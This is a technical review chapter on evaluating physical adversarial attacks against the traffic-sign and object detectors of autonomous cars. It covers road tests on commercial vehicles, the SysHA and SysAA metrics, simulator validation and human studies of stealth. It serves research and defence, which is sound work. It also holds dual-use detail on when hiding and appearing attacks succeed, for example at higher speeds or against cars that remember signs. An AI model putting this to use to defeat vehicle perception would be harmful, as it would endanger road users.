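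No combination had a success rate near 6.67%, so that figure does not describe a typical attack. If the six successes had fallen at random among the 90 runs, the chance that they would exactly fill two combinations would be less than one in a million. Success evidently depended on the particular combination of attack, sign and car. Three runs per combination are enough to reveal this pattern, but too few to measure any one combination's success rate precisely.

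One car was also more vulnerable than results on academic models had suggested. A commercial system is therefore not necessarily harder to attack than an academic model, and the overall average is a poor guide to that car's vulnerability.

A poorly rebuilt attack may fail where the original would have worked, so checking the rebuilt attack on the original model first helps a tester interpret a later failure on a car. In the 2023 study, a rebuilt RP2 attack achieved 61.0% in the original outdoor set-up, close to the published 63.5%.

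### Which cars remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that sign memory was a major reason for the low success rate. A dashboard icon is not enough to establish that a car has a memory, since the camera may still be detecting the sign. Testers can check by removing the sign from the camera's view after the icon appears and before the car passes the sign's position. If the icon disappears at once, the system relies on continued detection. If it disappears after a fixed time even when the car is stationary, the system uses a timer. If it stays until the car passes the sign's position, the memory is tied to location.

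Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, so a hiding attack failed against them if they detected the sign even once.

However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because no attack fooled the one car without memory, and an attack did fool a car with memory. The cars' detectors also differed from the detectors used to make the attacks, and four cars are too few to separate the two effects.

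If a sign from the previous run is still in the car's memory, a hiding attack may seem to fail and an appearing attack may seem to succeed. Wang and colleagues recommend driving the car away from the site after each run and making sure its memory has cleared.

### SysHA and SysAA

Wang and colleagues introduced two system-level measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, to estimate the effect of memory from frame-level results. Suppose a car travels a distance d towards a sign at speed v, and the tester divides that distance into n equal segments. The car crosses each segment in d/(nv) seconds. If the system takes t seconds per attempt to recognise the sign, it makes d/(nvt) attempts per segment.

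To hide the sign, the attack has to succeed on every attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this within one segment is the hiding rate raised to the power of the number of attempts. Multiplying across the segments gives the chance for the whole approach:

SysHA = product, over all segments, of (hiding rate in the segment)^(d/(nvt))

An appearing attack needs only one successful attempt. Its chance of success is therefore 1 minus the chance that every attempt fails:

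SysAA = 1 − product, over all segments, of (1 − appearing rate in the segment)^(d/(nvt))

A worked example of SysHA uses the original RP2 attack on YOLOv2. The calculation divides 30 metres into six 5-metre segments, with the car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). The car crosses each segment in 0.37 seconds, so the exponent is 0.37 when t is 1 second and 0.75 when t is 0.5 seconds.

| Distance from sign | Frame-level hiding rate | Chance of staying hidden, t = 1 s | Chance of staying hidden, t = 0.5 s |
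|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest segment | 41.8% | 72% | 52% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 42% | 18% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 59% | 34% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 85% | 73% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole approach | 56.8% (mean) | 15% (SysHA) | 2% (SysHA) |

A frame-level average of 56.8% therefore becomes a system-level rate of 15% or 2%, depending on how quickly the system recognises signs. The paper's average is 6.6% for speeds from 25 to 35 mph and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. This happens to be close to the 6.67% from the car tests, but it comes from one attack on one academic detector.

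The frame-level average counts YOLOv2's failure to find the clean sign at long range towards the attack's success, but SysHA does not. YOLOv2 found the clean sign in every frame within 10 metres, so the clean sign's SysHA is zero and the whole 15% is due to the attack.

### Testing the formula

The result is sensitive to how the segments are defined. In the 2023 measurements, the nearest segment ran only from 4 to 5 metres, so it was 1 metre long instead of 5. Using its true length raises SysHA from 15% to 20% for t = 1 second, and from 2% to 4% for t = 0.5 seconds.

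The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. During one approach, the print, the weather and the camera stay the same, so an attack that works in one segment is more likely to work in the next. Suppose the system gets two attempts to detect a sign, and the attack hides the sign on each with a probability of 50%. If the attempts are independent, the sign stays hidden 25% of the time. If they always have the same outcome, it stays hidden 50% of the time. Positive correlation therefore makes the true hiding rate higher than SysHA. For appearing attacks, correlation has the opposite effect. With the same probability on each attempt, the attack would succeed at least once 75% of the time if the attempts were independent, but only 50% of the time if they always had the same outcome.

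For RP2, if t is 0.37 seconds, the system gets one attempt per segment, and SysHA is the product of the six rates, or 0.65%. With the strongest possible positive correlation between segments, the true rate would equal the lowest rate of any segment, 10%. The same frame-level results are therefore compatible with system-level rates that differ by a factor of about 15. Repeated drives would narrow this range, because the tester could count how often the sign stays hidden for the whole approach.

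The formula also assumes that one successful attempt stores the sign in memory permanently. If a system requires several detections in a row, hiding a sign would be easier and making one appear would be harder. Outsiders rarely know the value of t, but a tester could estimate it by uncovering a clean sign for progressively shorter periods and noting when the icon stops appearing.

Speed has a large effect because it determines how many attempts the system gets to detect the sign. When t is 1 second, the system gets about 13 attempts over 30 metres at 5 mph, the speed used for the car tests, compared with about two at 30 mph. The RP2 attack's SysHA falls from 15% at 30 mph to about 0.001% at 5 mph. Slow tests therefore make hiding attacks harder on cars with memory, and an attack that fails at 5 mph may still work at road speed.

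The same calculation helps explain the drop from the published 51.6%. An attack that hid a sign on 51.6% of attempts at every distance would keep it hidden for a whole 30 mph approach only 23% of the time, even if it transferred perfectly to the car's detector. The rest of the drop could come from poor transfer, the low test speed or other differences between the cars and the academic models. Comparing 51.6% directly with 6.67% therefore overstates how much harder the cars' detectors were to fool with hiding attacks.

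SysHA measures whether the car ever recognises the sign, but the car must recognise it early enough to brake. In the 2023 simulator, stopping from 30 mph took about 15 metres. With t = 1 second, the chance that YOLOv2 misses the sign in all three segments beyond that distance is 85% with the RP2 attack and 87% with a clean sign. YOLOv2 misses even the clean sign too often at these distances for a braking test at 30 mph to be meaningful, whatever its SysHA over the full 30 metres.

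### Later tests on production vehicles

SysAA suggests that appearing attacks should do well against cars with memory, and a test published in November 2025 is consistent with this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested posters made with an image generator on cars from two leading brands. The car was meant to read one poster as a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another as a "children crossing" sign. The team placed the posters in front of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario, while an observer in the back seat checked the displays.

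The attack succeeded in 97% of passes overall, so with ten passes per scenario, probably only one failed. The team cleared the cars' memory between runs, as Wang and colleagues recommend, so that an early success could not carry over to later passes. This is strong evidence that appearing attacks can work on commercial cars, although the test covered only two systems and two kinds of sign on a sunny afternoon.

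In digital tests, images made without the adversarial part of the process fooled the detector less than 1% of the time. The paper does not report testing the cars with posters of such images as a control, so it is unclear how much the cars responded to the adversarial design and how much to a picture that resembled a sign.

A wrong icon is also easier to produce than a wrong manoeuvre. On the detector YOLOv4, the stop-sign version of the attack succeeded in every frame within 10 metres, for a SysAA of 100%. But a car travelling at 30 mph must react at least 15 metres away to stop at the sign. Over the three segments from 15 to 30 metres, SysAA was only about 35% for t = 1 second. The paper found a similar effect in a driving simulator, where three versions of earlier attacks never made the car stop because the detector recognised them too late. The new attack made it stop in all ten runs.

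Other studies use parts of a production car but don't test its decisions. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied flashing emergency lights, which can disrupt detection without a printed pattern. They recorded video with a Tesla Model 3, a car from an unnamed manufacturer and five off-the-shelf driver-assistance cameras, then analysed it with open detectors. In one example from the Tesla's camera, a detector's confidence score for a parked car was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

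The recordings include the effects of the real lens, sensor and image processing, but not the manufacturers' detectors, trackers or driving software. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not explain the 16 documented Tesla crashes into emergency vehicles that prompted the work. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights. NHTSA's statement makes the danger more plausible but does not show that missed detections caused the crashes.

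Researchers without access to a car's software can also build a smaller system that they control completely. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites the 2023 simulator result as a reason for testing on moving robots, where a wrong steering command changes the camera's next image. It describes an attack on automated lane centring in which patches on the road surface made a car leave its lane before a driver could react. Software that remembers signs gets no protection from that memory against this attack, because it has to keep estimating the lane's position as the car moves.

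### Running a test on a closed product

Tests of a closed product use the basic drive-by procedure, including its clean runs, but need some extra preparation. For an appearing attack, the tester should first confirm that the car displays no sign when it passes the empty site or an unoptimised poster. The tester should then check whether the car uses memory or map data, since both affect how to interpret every later run.

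A back-seat observer can record whether an icon appeared, but a synchronised video of the dashboard and the road also shows where the car was when it appeared. A tester with access to the CAN bus can log the exact time and compare it with the video to check whether the display adds a delay. If the claim concerns braking or steering, the tester must also measure the car's movement, because a correct icon does not guarantee a correct response.

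The log should also include the car's software version, because manufacturers can change the detector, the tracker or the display rules in an update. Two runs on the same car a month apart may therefore test different systems.

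## Using simulators and reconstructed scenes in place of field tests

Road tests are slow, and some are too dangerous to run. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of pedestrians whose patterned shirts confuse a car's detector, used a simulator because real trials would be expensive and could injure the pedestrians. A simulator also lets a tester repeat a car's approach exactly, once with the patch and once without. But the result applies to a real print only if the model responds to the rendered patch much as it would to a photographed one, and the tester has to check this against photographs.

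### Driving simulators

The usual choice is CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal video game engine. *Talk Proposal* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019) suggested using it to test altered stop signs in realistic scenes. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) later released *CARLA-GeAR*, a tool for generating such tests. It renders a patch on a billboard or the back of a truck and covers four tasks, including object detection and depth estimation.

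In a simulator, the tester controls the weather, the time of day and the position of every camera, vehicle and pedestrian. The simulated car can also react to its model's output, which makes system-level tests possible. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested two kinds of attack on three open-source driving programs in CARLA. Some attacks would have counted as successes in a model-level test because they made the model predict the wrong steering or stopping command, but in some programs a separate control module or a GPS-based rule overrode that command.

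Simulators only approximate light and materials. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), a test framework that uses CARLA's towns and vehicles, simulates heavier rain with more and faster droplets, thicker fog and slightly dimmer light. These changes do not make the patch itself wet and shiny. The engine also takes the patch's colours straight from a file, so the test leaves out any colour changes from printing.

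In some simulated tests, the scene contains a green rectangle, and software pastes the patch over it after the scene is rendered. This produces the same lighting errors as any other pasted patch. Phute and colleagues point out that if the software locates the rectangle a couple of pixels off, the patch's appearance can also change from one frame to the next.

A simulated run needs no print, car or test track, so most of the cost is in building and maintaining the scenes. CARLA's towns are invented, so a tester who wants a particular real junction has to model it. Small software differences can also change the pictures. Unreal Engine brightens its output for display on Windows, but saves the unconverted values on a Linux server without a screen. A grey of 0.20 rises to about 0.48 on the first and stays at 0.20 on the second, so two laboratories could run the same test on very different pictures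 unless they correct for this.

### Differentiable renderers

A differentiable renderer can calculate how a rendered picture would change if one point on the patch were slightly redder, which a game engine cannot do. An optimiser can therefore trace the detector's output back through the picture to the patch and adjust the patch step by step, so the same software can both optimise an attack and test it.

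Differentiable renderers give control over the object's shape, the camera and the lights. Mitsuba, a popular one, traces rays of light and handles shading more realistically than some alternatives. However, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) write in *UNDREAM* that such renderers do not support complex weather or moving scenes and take specialist knowledge to set up. UNDREAM combines Unreal Engine, which renders the scene, with Mitsuba, which calculates how to change the texture. The drawback is that this requires a new set of renders at every step of the optimisation.

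Some renderers simplify materials to save time. In UV-Attack, Li and colleagues modelled moving people with a neural network trained on video, and calculated the clothing's colour without using the viewing direction. This made the pattern quick to change, but each point on the cloth keeps the same colour from every angle, so the cloth has no sheen. The attack succeeded 92.7% of the time on rendered people and 85% of the time in a physical test with printed clothing. The people and poses differed between the tests, so the similar success rates are not evidence that the renderer is accurate.

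### A test of 100 simulated conditions

ALLUDE builds on UNDREAM and offers 10 pairs of scene and object, nine kinds of weather, five camera paths, three detectors and four optimisation methods, which give 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues tested 100 of them, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over the options for each factor. They excluded 14 combinations in which the detector could not find the clean object. In 40 of the remaining 86 (46.5%), the optimised texture reduced the detector's average precision for the object to below 0.5.

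The attack's success depended most on the kind of object. It worked on all eight traffic lights and eight of ten buses, but on only one of ten pedestrians and none of ten fire hydrants. Some of this difference may come from how the software wraps a texture around each object. Success also depended on the camera's path, falling from 78% for a fixed, raised camera to 20% for a flyover. Benchmarks with fixed viewpoints, such as *PADetBench* (2024), cannot measure this effect.

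Weather made no significant difference, but each texture had been optimised for the weather in which it was scored. An attacker can't change a real car's texture each time the weather changes, so Phute and colleagues ran a second test with fixed textures on one car, using the detector DETR. The averages below come from their results, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA are earlier attacks.

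| Texture | Clear noon, fixed camera | Night, fixed camera | Average of nine weather settings, fixed camera | Average of three moving-camera paths, clear noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Optimised in ALLUDE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

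The random texture hid the car at night just as well as the optimised ones, so the night results are not evidence that optimisation helps. With a moving camera, only RAUCA did better than the random texture. The texture optimised in ALLUDE hid the car in all nine weather settings when the camera was fixed, but did slightly worse than the random texture when the camera moved.

The earlier attacks may have done badly for reasons unrelated to the renderer. They were designed for other detectors, and Phute and colleagues had to refit them to a different layout of the car's surface.

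### Optimising and scoring in the same renderer

Every renderer gets some things wrong. An optimiser keeps any change that fools the detector, including changes that work only because of the renderer's mistakes. If the tester then scores the pattern in the same renderer, those mistakes inflate its measured success. UNDREAM's results have this weakness. Its attacks cut a detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 100% to 6.9%, but the team optimised and scored them in UNDREAM and did not test a printed version.

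Testing an attack in a new simulated scene does not show whether it would work in the physical world. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) optimised attacks in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested them in another. The buildings and streets were new, but the renderer was the same, and the detectors had also been trained on CARLA images.

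Testing a patch in a second renderer can reveal whether its effect depends on the renderer used to optimise it. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, recreated 20 CARLA scenes and used CARLA's engine to render patches optimised in two ways. Without a patch, the detector's average precision was 44.81%. A patch optimised by flat pasting reduced it only to 38.73%. One optimised with the engine rendering the patch at each step reduced it to 0%, with missed objects rising from 303 to 476 and false detections in the background from 10 to 157. The first patch failed to carry over to a new renderer, but the second was tested only in the engine used to optimise it, so its 0% does not show whether it would carry over to another.

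Xu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with real prints, scoring both kinds of attack in both settings. They made faint changes to six pictures, altering no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Pictures | Classified correctly as files | Classified correctly as photographs of prints |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Optimised on files | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Optimised with printing and photography included | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

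Each attack worked fully only in the setting used to optimise it. The test used only six pictures, but the results were similar with limits of 4 and 16 levels. The physical result is also tied to its setting, though less so, because Xu and colleagues used one printer and one phone throughout. Testing with a different printer would serve the same purpose as testing with a second renderer.

A second renderer can share the first one's simplifications, such as assuming perfect ink, so real photographs are a stronger check. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested several car camouflages in CARLA, then printed them as stickers for a 1:24 model car and took about 1,200 photographs of each. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision, so lower scores again mean a stronger attack.

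| Camouflage | CARLA | Model car, all lighting | Model car, normal light | Model car, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ACTIVE | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| GCAC | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| GRAC | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| R-PGA | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

ACTIVE was weaker than GCAC and GRAC in CARLA but much stronger on the model car. Another table in the paper assigns some of the CARLA scores to different attacks, but ACTIVE is weaker than the other two there too. On the model car, GCAC almost equaled ACTIVE in normal light and fell behind only in strong and low light. The CARLA test included six kinds of weather, one of them dark, but its average still didn't predict the order of the attacks on the model car.

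The two tests also used different ranges of camera angles, and the detector did much worse on the clean car in CARLA. The reversal therefore shows that this CARLA ranking was unreliable for choosing which design to print, but it doesn't show which part of the simulation caused the reversal.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

3D Gaussian splatting reconstructs a real place from photographs. Software estimates where the camera was for each photograph, then represents the scene as many soft, coloured ellipsoids called Gaussians. It adjusts their position, shape, opacity and colour until images rendered from the original camera positions match the photographs. It can then render the scene from new positions.

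The tester controls the camera's position and lens, but the light stays as it was in the photographs. A basic reconstruction does not separate a surface's own colour from the light falling on it, so shadows and highlights become part of the object. Each new site needs its own photographs, and the method works best if nothing in the scene moves.

Optimising an attack inside a basic reconstruction introduces another error. A Gaussian's colour can change with the viewing direction, which helps reproduce reflections. Lou and colleagues found that an optimiser can use this to show each camera a different pattern, which no print can do. Their method stores surface colour separately, along with properties such as roughness, so that they can change the lighting.

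Doing this for a whole outdoor scene ruined the reconstruction because too few photographs covered the edges, so they rebuilt only the target object this way and relit the background with an image-generating model. They had trained that model on pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, so the method still relies partly on simulation.

### AdvScene and its matched photographs

AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, is a rare case of a simulator tested against matched photographs. They used seven scenes, each with one object and about 305 photographs. The objects were three road signs, a binder, a book, an envelope and a laptop. They first rebuilt each clean scene with Gaussian splatting, then optimised a patch on a single view of the object to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label.

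The software added the patch to the reconstruction by recolouring Gaussians on the object's surface and adding smaller ones for fine detail. It limited how far the new Gaussians could move, so that the patch would not float off the surface. The patch's design was already fixed, so it could not be tuned to errors in the reconstruction.

Yuan and Zhang rendered this reconstruction from the estimated camera position of each photograph of the printed patch. They used the same positions for the pasted patches (flat overlays) described earlier. The table lists the attack success rate (ASR) for the photographs, the pasted patches and the rendered reconstruction.

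| Distance | Angle from head-on | Real photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay | AdvScene's error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% | −4.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% | +1.5 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% | −0.2 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% | +3.0 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% | +4.4 |
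| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% | −5.3 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% | +17.5 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% | +14.6 |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% | +0.7 |

AdvScene's average is less than a point from the real one because its errors offset each other. It overestimates the attack by about 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres and underestimates it in some closer positions. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. They treat the comparison as a calibration step and rely mainly on near and medium distances in their later tests.

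The overlay's errors cancel out even more. Its average is only 6.5 points too high, although it is wrong by about 60 points in close, oblique views. With all cells weighted equally, the mean absolute error is 19.0 points for the overlay and 6.3 for AdvScene.

Yuan and Zhang report the overall agreement as "consistency", which is 100% minus the difference between the two rates. AdvScene scores 99.30% and the overlay 93.54%. A model that predicted a 45% success rate regardless of the picture would score 99.74%.

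In the real photographs taken at angles over 45 degrees, the printed patches almost never worked within a metre but worked two thirds of the time between 1 and 3 metres. The most likely explanation is that the two groups of photographs mostly show different objects, since there were only seven objects and one or two could supply most of a group. The table is therefore better evidence about the simulator than about how distance affects patches in general.

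### Mapping the operational envelope

A reconstruction that passes such a check can provide far more views than a camera session. Yuan and Zhang use this kind of reconstruction to map a patch's operational envelope, the range of conditions in which it works. They vary the camera's orientation, its position relative to the object, and its lens settings, then calculate a success rate for each range of conditions. For hiding and untargeted attacks, they instead calculate the attack gain over clean renders.

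They rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 further scenes, 59 with everyday objects and 28 from driving footage. Targeted attacks were strongest near the view used to optimise them and weakened quickly as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the range of camera positions from which attacks worked was lopsided, because a car passes roadside signs on one side only. A patch optimised for an object in one scene, such as a book, rarely worked on the same kind of object in another scene.

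Changing the weight of the non-printability penalty made little difference to the envelope. None of these patches were printed, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty helps in practice.

### Validating a simulator

The AdvScene comparison provides most of a procedure for validating any of these substitutes:

1. Fix the patch, model and success criterion, and choose the largest acceptable error for a cell, such as 10 points.
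2. Check that the model recognises the clean object about equally often in renders and in photographs.
3. Photograph the object with the printed patch, and then with a control, from positions spread over every cell. Render the same views. Do not use these photographs to build or adjust the simulator.
4. Compare the success rates cell by cell, and report how many photographs and objects each cell contains.
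5. Compare the results frame by frame.
6. State the region in which the simulator met the chosen limit, and use it only there.

Yuan and Zhang do not report how often the photograph and render of the same frame gave the same result, and similar overall success rates do not show this. Between 1 and 3 metres and nearly head-on, the attack succeeded in 60.71% of photographs and 63.74% of renders. With those rates, the results could have matched in anywhere from 24% to 97% of frames. They would match in about 53% by chance.

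Two invented simulators illustrate the difference. Each has 100 matched pairs and a success rate of 60% in both the photographs and the renders.

| Outcome | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds in both | 55 | 36 |
| Only in the photograph | 5 | 24 |
| Only in the render | 5 | 24 |
| In neither | 35 | 16 |
| Frames that agree | 90% | 52% |

A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

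kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, so kappa is 0.79 for simulator A and 0 for simulator B. Simulator B gives the right average but no information about which views are dangerous, and mapping the operational envelope requires that information.

Each cell also needs about 96 independent photographs to measure a real rate near 50% to within 10 points, and neighbouring views of one object are not independent. A team with few objects can narrow its claim to those objects or combine cells.

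With a limit of 10 points, AdvScene passes in all six cells within 3 metres and fails in both cells beyond that distance. The flat overlay passes in only one of the eight cells. The trusted region for AdvScene would therefore be targeted attacks on the one classifier used in the comparison, using flat patches within 3 metres and in the original light.

The driving-scene results fall outside that region because they concern hiding attacks on detectors, and a car's camera is usually more than 3 metres from a roadside sign. Photographing a few printed signs at road distances and running the same detectors on the photos would show whether the region extends that far.

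## Measuring whether people notice the attack

The tests described so far measure how a machine responds to an attack. Many papers also call their attack stealthy, a claim about people that they often do not test. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that claimed a natural or stealthy appearance. Eleven of the 20 ran no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people.

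### Four claims under one word

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines stealthiness as "not easily noticed by the observer or imperceptible to human eyes". This definition combines two different claims, and papers use "stealthiness" for at least four different claims.

| Claim | What a test has to show | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see the pattern | People cannot tell the attacked object from a clean one | An inspector has the original for comparison |
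| It looks natural | People who look at it take it for wear, graffiti or decoration | The object has to stay in place for weeks |
| It attracts no attention in context | People passing by do not notice it or react | A driver is supervising the car, or a guard is watching the door |
| People still read the object correctly | People name the same sign or object as before | Other drivers rely on the sign and would report a wrong one |

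The first claim seldom matters for a printed attack, because passers-by have no clean copy to compare it with. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that the undisguised face of a person in disguise is only relevant if the defender saw it beforehand. The paper distinguishes between inputs that nobody can tell apart from the original and inputs that only have to look unsuspicious. The attacks listed in *The Outline of Deception* that imitate rust, snow, shadows or graffiti are of the second kind. Rust on a sign, for example, is visible, but few people would wonder who put it there.

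For an appearing attack the fourth claim is reversed, since people should *not* see the sign that the detector reports. The 2025 study *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* asked 121 people whether an image contained a real stop sign and, as a separate test of naturalness, whether it was likely to appear in daily life. An earlier attack that kept the word "STOP" did best on the daily-life question, at 63%, but 68% of participants also took it for a real stop sign. The study's own posters scored 41% on daily life, and 21% of participants took them for real stop signs. The daily-life results include no ordinary poster or sign, so it is hard to say whether 41% is low.

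A second study in the same paper, with 100 people, tested which features people and detectors rely on to recognise a stop sign. When the image generator left out the word "STOP", people recognised a stop sign in 19% of images, while the detector recognised one in 82%.

### Distances that software can calculate

The simplest measures compare the attacked picture with the clean one. One is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. It works tolerably well for faint digital noise but not for visible marks. Brightening 10,000 pixels by 10 levels and darkening 100 pixels by 100 levels both give an L2 distance of 1,000, yet the first change could pass for slightly brighter sunlight, while the second is a dark spot. When Morgulis and colleagues chose signs for their road test, they found that L2 and the similar L1 distance did not reflect how visible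 the changes were.

Two more elaborate measures are SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares features extracted by a neural network. Li and colleagues checked both against human ratings of naturalness, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two measures put the pictures in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On rendered pictures, SSIM scored 0.46 and LPIPS 0.11. On 504 real photographs, SSIM fell to 0.36 and LPIPS changed sign, to −0.27. Li and colleagues advise against using either as an indicator of naturalness in physical tests. Their own network, trained on human ratings, scored 0.75 on rendered pictures but only 0.43 on the photographs, which is better than the alternatives but not good enough to replace people.

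### Ratings, choices and eye tracking

The human ratings came from the first dataset on the naturalness of physical attacks. It contains 2,688 pictures of cars from the CARLA simulator, showing five attacks, a clean car and a car with ordinary decorative paint. Li and colleagues recruited 126 people with an average age of 22 on a campus. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds before rating its naturalness from 1 to 5.

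The most natural-looking attack had an average rating of 2.77, compared with 3.93 for the clean car. Attacks looked more natural from further away and in brighter light, and changing the viewing conditions raised ratings by up to 35%. The ranking of the attacks also depended on the view. The UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack on average, but less natural at 10 metres and from some angles, so a single photograph of each could have supported either ranking.

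AdvCam had seemed much more natural in the paper that introduced it. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked 130 online participants whether pictures were "natural and realistic", and they said yes to 81% of the AdvCam pictures and 19% of those with a plain adversarial patch. The later ratings used different objects and a different question, so the results don't contradict each other. Every picture in the 2020 study was adversarial, so there is no score for untouched photographs to compare with the 81%.

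Recent studies vary a good deal in what they ask and whom:

- *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) had 32 people rate the realism of traffic signs from 1 to 5, with no time limit. Each group of pictures included a real sign, and the paper's simulated damage scored close to it. Seventeen of the 32 had a background in computer vision.
- *IAP* (2025) showed pairs of clean and attacked pictures to 28 people with a machine-learning background and asked which was adversarial. They picked out the new patch 4.2% of the time and an earlier one 94.5% of the time.
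- *Seeing Isn't Believing: Context-Aware Adversarial Patch Synthesis via Conditional GAN* (2025) calls a patch realistic if at least eight of ten evaluators think it blends in. If 70% of people in general would think so, a panel of ten would still reject the patch about 60% of the time.
- *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) asked which of several methods best matched a reference area. The winner of such a ranking may still be obvious to everyone.

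The 4.2% in *IAP* is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two pictures, presumably because most participants chose a third option, that both pictures looked clean. The result shows that they were not confident enough to say either picture had been attacked. A true forced-choice test, in which people must pick one picture even when unsure, might have shown that they could do better than chance.

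Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) present the most careful framework for such studies in *SCOOTER*, although it covers only digital images. They mixed real pictures with altered ones, avoided wording that hinted at the purpose, and screened out participants with colour blindness, who might miss changes of colour. They counted an attack as imperceptible only if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real pictures. In tests with 346 participants, all six attacks were noticeable.

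Li and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. People rated an attack as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. DAS, one of the five attacks, was designed to evade human attention but produced no distinctive gaze pattern. The participants knew they had to judge naturalness, so they were inspecting the picture, whereas a driver looking for a gap in traffic may never look at the car.

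### Observers who do not know about the attack

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) came closer to testing attention with a user study, described in its 2026 version. In the attack, sunlight passes through slots in a canopy and draws bright stripes on a shaded road, which lane-keeping software mistakes for lane markings. Sixty licensed drivers, who believed the study was about different weather conditions, watched simulated driving videos and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. They missed the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road.

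*FlyTrap* (2025) tested an umbrella whose printed pattern draws a camera drone towards the person it is following. Its 200 online participants first watched a video of somebody with an umbrella in a crowd on a dry day, and 58% said they had not noticed the person. The participants then compared the attack umbrella with eight from shops. It tied for third most eye-catching, and ten participants picked it as the most suspicious. The shop umbrellas are a good control because some of them are also garish. The 58% figure is less informative because it measures whether people noticed somebody with an umbrella, not whether they noticed the pattern on it.

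Noticing an attack helps a driver only if there is still time to act. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) studied patches that look like dirt on the road. Without mentioning security, it showed people the driver's view at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the attack would succeed, and asked whether they would take over. More people chose to take over as the patch got closer, but the paper puts the last useful moment to take over at about 2.5 seconds, so a driver who notices the attack and takes over at 1 second may still crash.

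### Hits and false alarms

A miss rate of 80% sounds like good evidence of stealth, but it depends on how readily people report anything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this willingness from the ability to tell the difference. It needs two rates: the hit rate, which is the share of attacked trials that people report, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean trials that they report. The usual measure is

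d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell attacked objects from clean ones. The last column of this invented example converts d′ into the accuracy expected in a forced choice between two pictures.

| Study | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Expected forced-choice accuracy |
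|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 79% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | 57% |
| C | 30% | 28% | 0.06 | 52% |

The attack in A is by far the easiest to notice, but if a paper reported only hits, it would appear just as stealthy as the one in C. The attack in B would appear the most conspicuous, because the participants in B were suspicious of everything.

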